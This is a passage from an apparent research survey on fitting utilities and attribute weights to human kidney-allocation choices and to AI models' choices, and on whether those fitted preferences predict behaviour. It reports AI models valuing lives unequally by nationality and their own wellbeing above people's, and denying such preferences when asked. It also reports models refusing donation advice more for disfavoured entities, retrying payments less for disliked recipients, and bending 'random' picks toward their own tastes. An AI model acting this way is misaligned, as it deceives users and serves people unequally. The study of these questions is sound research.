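These descriptions may not be accurate. The judges Hoffman studied misreported their own weights. Cousins and colleagues tested whether thresholds and interactions improve predictions. Their model learns a separate curve for each attribute and lets one attribute change how the others count. It was 90% accurate in both earlier studies, no better than a weighted sum in the first and one percentage point better in the second.

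For one person, the model gave the first dependent much more weight than the second, and counted years of life only when a patient had no dependents. It was 78% accurate, compared with 76% for the weighted sum. The first study allowed at most two dependents, so a threshold could have little effect on the predictions. It would matter more in a choice between a patient with one dependent and a patient with six.

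Thirteen interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. Some hoped a computer would be impartial or would spare them guilt, while others feared it would lack empathy. One worried that an AI system would not share their thought process and might rank patients differently. A weighted sum that predicts nine out of ten of this person's choices might still not reassure them, because it could reach the same answers in a way they reject.

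### Changed views and random lapses

An up-to-date profile should change when someone's answer changes because they have thought again, but not when it changes because they were tired. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of this difference, *Moral Change or Noise?*, with five sessions about two days apart. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these participants departed from their usual answer on repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time. People who kept coming back may be more careful than most, so these figures could be too low for the general public.

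This study confirmed that people answered less consistently on difficult cases, where the two patients' scores were close. It estimated the weights without using the repeated cases. Boerstler and colleagues had included those cases, so inconsistent answers could themselves have made the scores look close.

The researchers then divided people by whether their answers to repeated cases were stable and whether the models fitted to their sessions agreed. Individually fitted models had an error rate on held-out choices that was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

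Two results suggest that some people's views shifted. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Predictions for the least stable group also got worse as more questions passed since the model was fitted, and this decline was clear in three of four tests. Random lapses at a constant rate would produce neither pattern.

The paper also reports that this group's weights moved further from session to session, but its measure adds up all the changes so far, so it can only rise. Some of those changes must come from fitting a model to only 60 answers.

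Even a lasting change may not come from careful thought. The most stable people came to rely more on their most important attribute as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they thought, or become tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a third possibility, that some people have no opinion until they are asked and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

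### Whether averaging solves the problem

Random lapses cancel out over enough answers, so repeating a question works well for finding a person's usual choice. If someone chooses patient A 86% of the time and their lapses are independent, they will choose A at least three times out of five about 98% of the time. Their next single answer is still only 86% predictable, but their usual choice may be a better guide for an AI system acting on their behalf than their answer on any one day.

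Averaging helps less in close cases. If someone picks A 60% of the time, a majority of five answers will favour A only about 68% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients even if the chooser is indifferent. If the person's views are changing, an average over sessions mixes the old view with the new one.

Averaging over people also removes lapses, but it doesn't remove disagreement between people. With thousands of respondents, a researcher could measure the 53% to 47% split in the second study very precisely and still predict poorly for the many people who consistently choose patient B. In the larger study, a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers was less affected by instability, with an error rate only five points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. But it made more errors than the individually fitted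 models in every group, even the least stable.

For the kidney exchange, averaging many people's answers may be enough. Random lapses pull all the choice percentages towards 50% but tend to leave the ranking of patients unchanged, and the program's matches depended almost entirely on that ranking. A tool that advises one doctor can't rely on other people's answers in the same way. If the doctor gives conflicting answers to the same case, the tool could show them both answers and ask which one they stand by.

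## Utilities and value rankings fitted to AI models' choices

Unlike the people in the kidney studies, an AI model can answer the same question twenty times in separate conversations with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can collect far more choices from it than from any one person. They have used these choices to estimate the utilities of outcomes and the weights on attributes, and to rank thousands of values.

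### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices 23 AI models made between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes range from receiving a coffee mug to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Their program first selects random pairs, then focuses on pairs whose utilities look close and on outcomes that have rarely come up. They use 8,965 pairs to estimate 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome.

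The utilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted its majority answer on 92.0% of held-out pairs. Utilities fitted in the same way to a simulated model that answers at random were right only 50.3% of the time, so the method doesn't find consistent preferences where there are none. Accuracy was generally higher for AI models that did better on a broad test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin flip settled each pair.

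The 92.0% applies to new pairings, many of which must have been easy to predict because the researchers chose the held-out pairs at random. A random pair may set a coffee mug against a large fall in global poverty, and anyone could guess GPT-4o's choice between those without a fitted utility.

Mazeika and colleagues also find that capable models have very similar utilities, so another AI model's utilities would be a tougher comparison than random answers. If a Llama model's utilities predicted nearly 92% of GPT-4o's choices, we would learn little from the result about GPT-4o's particular values.

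### Scoring outcomes that were in no question

Researchers who fit a separate utility to each outcome usually can't score a new option unless it is a gamble over outcomes they have already scored. If an AI model's choices follow expected utility, a coin toss between $100 and nothing is worth the average of the two utilities, so a researcher can score the gamble without asking the model about it. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities of gambles from models' choices and compared them with the probability-weighted averages of the outcomes' utilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the question gave no probabilities and the model had to estimate them, as with an upcoming election.

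The researchers also looked for utilities in the AI models' activations, the thousands of internal numbers a model produces when it processes a description of an outcome. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these activations, to predict the average and spread of each outcome's utility. For a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, the probes predicted choices with accuracy close to chance. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, they predicted choices almost as accurately as the separately fitted utilities did.

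The probes show that a large model's activations contain information about an outcome's utility when the model reads about that outcome alone. A probe could in principle also score a new outcome from its description. Testing this requires leaving whole outcomes out of the training data, because a probe that uses thousands of activations can reproduce almost any 500 numbers. A probe that passed this test might still be detecting how pleasant a description sounds, so researchers would also have to change the activations and see whether the model's choices change.

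### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues estimated utilities for outcomes with different numbers of lives, $N$, and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b.$$

The researchers then calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. With invented values of 0.5 for $a$ and 1.15 for $b_1-b_2$, the rate is about ten to one. The paper reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

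Critics object that a statement about trading lives sounds like a prediction that GPT-4o would use those trade-offs when giving military advice, comparing charities or setting safety standards for a company's workers. The experiment did not test any of these uses. The researchers asked the model which of two short descriptions it preferred, fitted utilities to the answers, fitted curves to the utilities, and solved for the numbers at which the curves were equal.

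The question was also ambiguous. Its options were "observations about the state of the world", and the model had to choose which implied state it would prefer. The model could treat this as a choice between two pieces of news, and the news that ten Americans have been saved does not imply that anyone in Japan has died.

In their defence, Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves often fit the utilities very well, and that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they reworded the questions. Defenders of the experiment add that hypothetical preferences matter even if a model doesn't act on them. Most people would worry about a colleague who said foreigners' lives were worth less, even if that colleague had never harmed a foreigner.

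This is a good reason to study the answers, but it doesn't make the ratio reliable. Small errors in utility become large errors in the exchange rate. In the invented example, an error of 0.35 in the gap between the two values of $b$ doubles or halves the rate. The curve also implies that going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10. That plausibly describes how good a piece of news sounds, but it would be a strange rule for a hospital to follow. The ratio is therefore weak evidence about any decision in which lives are at stake.

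### When the model can decline to choose

The preference between countries also depends on which answers the model can choose from. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

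Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the question's format shapes the apparent preference. But GPT-4o may also have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer to questions about nationality, while still leaning towards some countries when it has to choose. Testing it with unequal numbers of lives would help separate these explanations. A model that values all lives equally should prefer saving ten people to saving nine, whatever their countries. If GPT-4o still answers "no preference", it is declining to compare the lives rather than valuing them equally.

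Neutral answers are common on other topics too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that, across 24 AI models, between 48.2% and 100% of answers to questions about stated preferences were neutral when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends". The two answers mean different things. "Depends" may be the best reply to a question that leaves out an important fact, but a utility fitted to forced choices doesn't show that the model's choice depends on that fact. The utility may also predict a choice that the model would rarely make in ordinary use, where it can ask for more detail.

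### Option order and wording

AI models sometimes pick the same letter whichever option it stands for. When GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how the models express indifference when they have to choose. For example, GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first, but it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000.

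Averaging the answers from both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the researchers found that this made the utilities much better at predicting held-out pairs. That improvement doesn't prove the models are indifferent, because averaging would also remove a meaningless habit of picking A. The car example doesn't prove it either, because a slight bias towards A would decide only close choices. The explanation doesn't matter for predicting the average answer, but to predict a single answer, the analyst needs to know which option came first.

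The evidence is mixed on whether the wording of questions affects the fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the labels of the options, and inserted the questions into long records of programming work. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across these conditions, as did those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

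Khan and colleagues found much less stability in five AI models, including GPT-4o. They asked the models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries. In a separate test, the models rated cover letters rewritten to express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first significantly changed the results for three of the six pairs of values.

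Both sets of results may be right, because they measure different things. A correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes depends mostly on the large gaps, such as the one between a mug and an asteroid, and can stay high even when outcomes with similar utilities swap ranks. Averaging over both orders of the options also removes an effect that Khan and colleagues set out to measure. The broad order of an AI model's preferences therefore seems fairly stable across wordings, but a trade-off between two similar outcomes may not be. An analyst who needs a particular trade-off should test it in several wordings.

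### Slightly better outcomes

A harder test of consistency is to improve an outcome slightly, as in the argument about the lawyer and the clarinettist. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took many outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used an AI model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. In an invented example, an outcome about freedom of speech might range from permission to criticise the local council to permission to criticise anyone in power. The researchers checked the order of the versions with another AI model and kept 100 of these seven-step "ladders". They tested 16 configurations, each an AI model with reasoning switched on or off. Each configuration chose between each step and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair.

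A model with consistent preferences should choose the better steps over a given outcome at least as often as it chooses the worse ones. The last column below gives the share of cases in which this held across all seven steps:

| AI model | Chose the better of two steps | Never chose a better step less often |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% |
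| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% |
| Average of all configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always recognised the improvement when they compared two steps directly, but their choices often didn't reflect it when they compared each step with something else. Incommensurability or sensitivity to small changes in wording could produce this pattern.

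The measure in the last column can be too strict or too lenient. It counts any dip as a failure, however small. GLM-4.5 Base, which has had only the first stage of training, passed in just 10.1% of cases, even though steadily rising curves fitted its choices almost perfectly. But a model also passes if it rejects all seven steps every time, which doesn't show whether it responds to the improvements. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed very little from the bottom of the ladders to the top.

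Ajavi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not come from scale, because GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4. Given the faults in the measure, this result is only moderate evidence against the trend Mazeika and colleagues found. Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Despite these inconsistencies, the choices were easy to predict. The researchers fitted a logistic model to 80% of the pairs, with one weight for the position on the ladder and a constant for each of the 30 other outcomes. They then compared held-out answers in which the AI model had chosen the step with held-out answers in which it had not. On average, the fitted model assigned a higher probability of choosing the step to the first kind 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled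 the positions. A fitted model can therefore predict new pairings accurately even when the choices frequently violate the order that the utilities are supposed to represent.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, found still less consistency in a more demanding task. In each of 161 rounds, an AI model had to pick one of 100 sets of answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone pain. The sets changed each round, and getting closer to the model's preferred answer on one question could mean moving further from its preferred answer on another. A utility function can explain all of a model's choices only if they never contradict one another.

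Seror compared each of 39 AI models with simulated choosers that picked at random from the same sets. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of these choosers. About two would have passed by luck, so some of the seven probably had fairly stable preferences. The test did not clearly distinguish the other 32 models' choices from random ones. It may have understated their consistency, because the 100 sets on offer could leave out the one a consistent model would have picked.

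### Weights on four attributes

All the utilities above belong to whole outcomes. Freedman and Toni instead estimated how much each attribute counts, using the low, medium and high ratings described earlier. They tested four AI models, each with and without reasoning, on choices between drugs, public policies and software. In every problem, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The table compares their fitted weights on the 100 test problems with two simple rules, which are to weight all attributes equally and to count the attributes on which each option is better:

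| Type of choice | Fitted weights | Equal weights | Counting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 70.3% | 62.4% |
| Policies | 83.2% | 68.6% | 63.8% |
| Software | 80.0% | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| All | 80.4% | 69.2% | 63.4% |

Equal weights did as well as fitted ones in many of the studies of expert judgment, but here they were 11 percentage points worse. We should expect this when attributes conflict in every problem.

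The additive formula doesn't seem to cause the remaining errors, because a lookup table with a separate prediction for each combination of differences between the options was 80.6% accurate. The AI models' inconsistency explains more of the errors. When the researchers repeated a problem or changed the order of its attributes or options, two answers agreed only 73.3% of the time. If every problem were equally difficult, a model would have given its usual answer about 84% of the time. A predictor that ignores order can therefore be at most about 84% accurate, and the fitted weights come close to that.

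Most of the profiles in the test problems had probably appeared in training, but four weights and a constant are too few to memorise all 81 possible profiles, so they should predict choices involving new profiles about as well. Another experiment, on plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, supports this. It used six attributes, which allow 729 profiles, so roughly a third of the profiles in the test were probably new. The weights predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's. This is fairly good evidence that the weights also work for new options, as long as the same few labels describe them.

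### The attribute that decided the choice

Freedman and Toni also asked each AI model to name the most important attribute in its choice, then compared the answer with the fitted weights. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety, and one drug is better than another by one level on efficacy and two on safety. Efficacy adds 1.2 points to its lead and safety adds 1.6, so safety is the decisive attribute even though it has the smaller weight.

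The attribute the AI model named matched the decisive one only 61.0% of the time. Part of the mismatch arises because the researchers took the decisive attribute to be the one that best supported the predicted choice, and about a fifth of those predictions were wrong. In these cases, the model would normally name an attribute that favoured the option it had actually chosen, so a match was very unlikely. Among correctly predicted choices, the agreement was probably about 76%.

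Near ties account for some of the remaining disagreement. In a version of the comparison based on the actual choices, the two disagreed 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed the most similar amounts, and 11.0% of the time where one attribute was furthest ahead.

The researchers then took 314 cases of disagreement and set one attribute to "medium" for both options. This changed the AI model's choice 59.6% of the time when they used the attribute identified by the weights, compared with 30.6% when they used the one the model had named. The weights therefore showed what would change a choice more reliably than the model's explanation did, much as with the judge whose weights differed from his account of them. The explanations weren't arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of the border on its label,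 the models named the border in only about 0.2% of cases.

### A ranking of 3,302 values

An experiment with four attributes leaves out most of the values that might affect an AI model's choices. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, covers many more. It analysed the responses of twelve AI models to over 300,000 scenarios that set values against each other, and found systematic differences between model families in which values they prioritised. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models have similar utilities, but their list includes many outcomes that almost anyone would rank the same way, and differences are easier to see in scenarios where good values conflict.

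In a post on the Alignment Forum, a researcher who signs as Tim used 43,960 of these questions to rank 3,302 values for each AI model. The values come from a study of what Claude expresses in real conversations, and have labels such as "copyright respect", "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint". The AI models answered a user's question in their own words rather than choosing between labels, and an automatic grader scored how strongly each answer expressed the two values at stake. Tim treated each question as a contest between the two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, with an extra term for questions whose wording favoured one side.

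There are more than five million possible pairs of values, and the questions cover less than 1% of them. Each value comes up about 27 times on average. To test the rankings, Tim fitted them to 90% of the questions and predicted which value would win in the other 10%, repeating this with 50 random splits. Accuracy varied widely between models:

| AI model | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
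| Grok-4 | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o3 | 62.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.4% |

These are again new pairings of known values, although each question also describes a new situation. Tim split the questions at random, so questions about the same two values could appear in both the training and test data, which would make the test easier. The accuracy of always picking the value that the wording favours would be a fairer baseline than 50%.

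GPT-4o's score here is low compared with the 92.0% in *Utility Engineering*, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one comes from majority answers and the other from single answers. The gap may also arise because GPT-4o's priorities among these values change with the situation, which a ranking with one number per value can't represent. Combining similar labels might help, but Tim merged only a few, leaving 2,940.

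Tim also checked whether the rankings hold in longer conversations. The test used Petri, an Anthropic program in which one AI model talks with another to probe its behaviour, and an automatic grader scored each value from 1 to 10. It covered 20 pairs of values, with four conversations for each pair, and four AI models whose held-out accuracy had been high. Within each model, the value that ranked higher in the single answers also tended to score higher in the conversations.

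The match was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its value scores were closer together. Its scores for dramatic craft and narrative restraint differ by 1.73, which corresponds to an 85% chance that dramatic craft wins. Grok-4's scores for the same two values differ by 7.10, which makes the result almost certain. The rankings were less reliable for comparing models. When they indicated that one model favoured a value more strongly than another model did, this held in the conversations for some pairs of models but not others.

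The 20 pairs were also easier than most, because Tim looked for ones where the rankings showed strong preferences and large differences between models. The result therefore suggests that large gaps in the rankings carry over from single answers to whole conversations, but it isn't evidence about close trade-offs. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's highly ranked values generally didn't change whether it refused.

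## Whether fitted AI preferences predict other behaviour

Most accuracy figures for AI models so far come from held-out questions much like the ones used for fitting. Companies and users usually want to know whether a model will, for example, give slanted advice or do worse work for a cause it ranks low. Using fitted preferences to answer such questions means predicting behaviour in a new setting.

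### Three explanations of a failed prediction

Suppose a kidney allocator's answers give a high weight to having dependents. The hospital then asks her to phone patients' insurers and argue for treatment. An analyst predicts that she will spend longer on the phone for patients with children, but she spends about the same time on every patient.

The profile may be wrong if dependents got a high weight only because the questionnaire drew attention to them. Or it may be right but not affect how hard she works here, because she works equally hard for all her patients, whoever she thinks should get a kidney first. Or she may be unable to act on her values in this task, for example if the phone system ends every call after ten minutes.

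We can check each explanation in a different way. If the profile is wrong, her choices in other tasks should also disagree with it. If she has no room to act, nothing will lengthen her calls. If her calls get longer when her manager asks her to try harder, but not when the patient has children, the profile is probably right but isn't motivating her.

A mistaken belief can look like any of these, for example if she doesn't know which patients have children. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in a simple grid world where the researchers knew the best move at each step. When the AI model made a bad move, its activations could still contain the information it needed. A poor choice therefore doesn't show that a model has the wrong preferences, or even that it lacks the relevant facts.

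### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed AI models on 72 entities that might receive a donation. They asked each model which of two entities it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs, and turned the answers into a score for each entity. In separate conversations, they then measured several kinds of behaviour:

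| Behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice (more often for entities ranked low) | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | 0.64 and 0.55 for two models, −0.24 for a third, no clear relation for the other two |
| Success at longer tasks using tools | No significant difference between top and bottom entities |

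The donation advice followed the preferences very closely, but the donation question differed little from the preference question. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single list, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the pairwise scores. The advice therefore matched the preferences about as closely as two measures of the same preferences matched each other. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" may both lead a model to work out which entity does more good. The result still matters to users, who may not know that the advice follows the model's existing preferences.

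Refusing to answer is less like stating a preference. The researchers measured refusals by repeating each question up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer. Models needed more attempts when they ranked an entity low. When they ranked both entities low, the number of attempts rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects, so adding those effects would underpredict refusals for these pairs.

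The reasons given in refusals also varied with the models' preferences. For three models, 51% to 61% of refusals involving their least-preferred entities described the donation as a personal decision, compared with 96% to 99% of those involving their most-preferred entities.

For the reading test, the researchers told the models that the user was in a competition and would donate any winnings to a particular entity. Model C answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for the entities it ranked lowest and 89.5% for those it ranked highest, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. Its correlation of 0.64 looks much stronger because each entity's accuracy is an average over thousands of questions, which removes most of the noise. An entity's rank would barely help predict whether Model C will get a given question right.

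The 69 longer tasks included web research and hacking challenges. On these, the researchers compared only each model's top five and bottom five entities. They could not have reliably detected an effect as small as the one in the reading test, so the result rules out large differences in performance but not small ones.

Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons why preferences might predict advice but not performance. Training AI models to be helpful may lead them to perform well regardless of who benefits. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, which are enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to make a model try harder. Under both explanations, the profile is accurate, but the preferences it describes don't affect performance. If helpfulness training is the reason, though, they could still affect performance in tasks where it is less clear what being helpful requires.

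### Writing for a preferred cause

Writing quality can vary more than the answer to a yes-or-no question, so preferences have more room to affect it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities to seven AI models' choices between outcomes. The outcomes were political policies and lives saved among different nationalities, religions and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

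Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that if the piece won a competition, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome. This outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking, and nothing else in the prompt changed. Three AI judges, which did not see the outcome, compared the two pieces. The researchers left ties out of the results and ran the same kind of comparison for other changes to the prompt:

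| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version's piece won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Standard prompt used in the effort test | 48.6% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

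The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any benefit from offering a preferred outcome is small. The offer showed no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort showed a reliable benefit in 25 of them.

An inability to write better is unlikely to explain this, because appeals for effort did improve the writing. Weak incentives also seem an unlikely explanation, because larger gaps in utility did not produce more wins, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives led to no better work than a prompt that named no outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences describe the models' choices but do not act as incentives.

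The appeals for effort are weaker evidence than they first appear, because an appeal is also an instruction, and a model may follow it by writing more. Essays written after an appeal were 17 words longer on average and the failure reports were 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer pieces. The comparison shows that the judges could detect a change in the writing, but it doesn't prove that the models had been holding back effort that a good enough incentive could release.

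The lower-ranked outcomes were also not very bad. For three of the four kinds of outcome, both versions of the prompt offered to save lives, and a model has little reason to write a poor essay just because those lives belong to a group it ranks lower. The result for harmful outcomes shows that a bad enough outcome can affect the writing. But the researchers didn't fit utilities to those outcomes, so we don't know whether utilities would have predicted how much the writing got worse.

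Zhou and Ackerman argue that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable if the worry is that a model will secretly work harder for some causes, but it is less reassuring about advice, where a model can mislead someone just by reporting its ranking.

### Persistence and random picks

A third study, *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), found signs that preferences do affect effort. In one experiment, a user asked an AI model to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient. The payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times the model tried before giving up. They ran the task 50 times for each recipient and excluded refusals.

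All three models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like a donation to each recipient. These ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory and had only about 17 recipients. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's correlation would run from about −0.1 to 0.75. The evidence is therefore reasonably good for Claude and weak for Gemini.

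Besides liking for the recipient, having a choice of recipient also influenced how often Claude and Gemini tried. Both tried most often when they could choose, even though the researchers had also tested the recipients the models chose. A utility for each recipient can't represent this effect.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why preferences mattered here and not in the writing tasks:

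- The payment itself would have benefited the recipient, whereas an essay would help a cause only if it won a competition.
- The recipients included political parties and other controversial organisations. Much of the correlation could come from models giving up early on recipients they disapprove of, which would fit with the worse writing for harmful causes.
- The models were different, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable ones because of the cost.
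- Nobody had said how often to retry. Three attempts and thirty are both defensible, while a request for a good essay already sets a standard.

Giving the same models the same recipients in both tasks could separate these explanations. The models' freedom to decide when to stop seems especially likely to matter, because another experiment by Betley and colleagues varied how much freedom they had.

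In this experiment, a group of friends visiting Los Angeles could not agree on what to do the next day and asked an AI model to pick one of two activities completely at random. The researchers used 100 activities, from a ramen crawl to a deer hunt, and compared how often a model picked each one with how much it said it liked it. They repeated the test with two tools, a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second and a coin flip:

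| AI model | Correlation with no tool | With a clock | With a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

A model given a clock still has to decide how to turn the digits into a choice, and it can do so after seeing them, while a coin leaves it much less to decide. With the coin, the ratings no longer predicted any model's picks, although there is no reason to think the models' preferences had changed. A researcher who had run only the coin-flip version might have wrongly concluded that the ratings were meaningless.

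The picks may not reflect what the models themselves like. GPT-5.5's answers about how good each activity would be for the user predicted its picks almost as well (0.80).

Preferences can also have little effect when a model follows a firm rule. Tim suggests that training may have given the models something like hard rules about refusals, which would explain why appealing to their highly ranked values generally didn't change how they responded to borderline requests. If so, a ranking of 3,302 values could be accurate and still not help predict those responses.

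*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports how twenty models chose between tasks that they then had to perform. All twenty had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. These choices had consequences, unlike most of those in *Utility Engineering*, but they don't show how well a model does the work.

### The costs of a wrong diagnosis

The experiments above test whether a model acts on its preferences about who benefits. Many practical decisions depend instead on how it weighs two kinds of mistake. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models that had to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or defer the decision. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

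The researchers inferred three costs from each model's decisions: the cost of a false alarm, of a missed illness and of deferring. To do this they also needed the model's beliefs, so they asked it separately for the probability that each patient was ill. With invented costs of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, the expected costs are:

| Believed chance of illness | Diagnose as ill | Diagnose as healthy | Defer | Best decision |
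|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Healthy |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Ill |

An analyst can infer how the model weighs these outcomes from its beliefs and decisions alone. This model switches from "healthy" to deferring at 12.5%, so deferring must be an eighth as bad as a missed illness. It switches from deferring to "ill" at 50%, so deferring must be half as bad as a false alarm. A missed illness is therefore four times as bad as a false alarm. If the model's actual belief was 25% when it reported 12.5%, the same decisions would imply that a missed illness is only twice as bad. Real models don't switch at exact points, so the researchers used a version of the logistic rule for three options.

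They also asked the models to state their own costs. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with the costs their decisions implied. The next table gives the share of decisions that matched the best decision under each set of costs:

| AI model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt supplied the true probability |
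|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some domains, where predicting "defer" for every patient would do well. Even so, the stated costs did very badly. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they matched fewer decisions than a random choice among the three options would.

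A harder test is to predict how models' decisions change when a user gives new instructions. The researchers told the models which costs to use, then compared the actual improvement in their decisions with the improvement expected if the models adopted those costs exactly and kept the same beliefs. The correlation was 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation in actual improvement.

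Much of the error came from models following the instructions imperfectly. They usually moved towards the requested costs, but often stopped short or went too far, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved the wrong way in 25% of settings. When the researchers refitted the costs to the decisions made after the instruction, the correlation rose to 0.91. That figure helps explain what the instruction did, but it isn't a forecast, because the refitting required those later decisions.

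When the prompt supplied the true probability of illness, the predicted improvements had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual ones. This should have been a simpler case, since the probability gives the model better information without changing its costs. But seeing a probability made the models act as though deferring had become more costly. After the researchers refitted the costs, the correlation was 0.75. Costs fitted to one prompt therefore predicted decisions poorly under another prompt that differed only by an added number.

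### From single choices to games

In a game with another player, a model's choice also depends on what it expects the other player to do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared weights from 15 sets of one-off choices, many of them standard in behavioural economics, with weights fitted to three games. They tested Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, and scored each outcome as

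$$U = w_m\big[(1-a)X + aY\big] - w_q|X-Y| + w_eE,$$

where $X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The share $a$ measures altruism. It is 0 for a model that values only its own payoff and 0.5 for one that values both payoffs equally.

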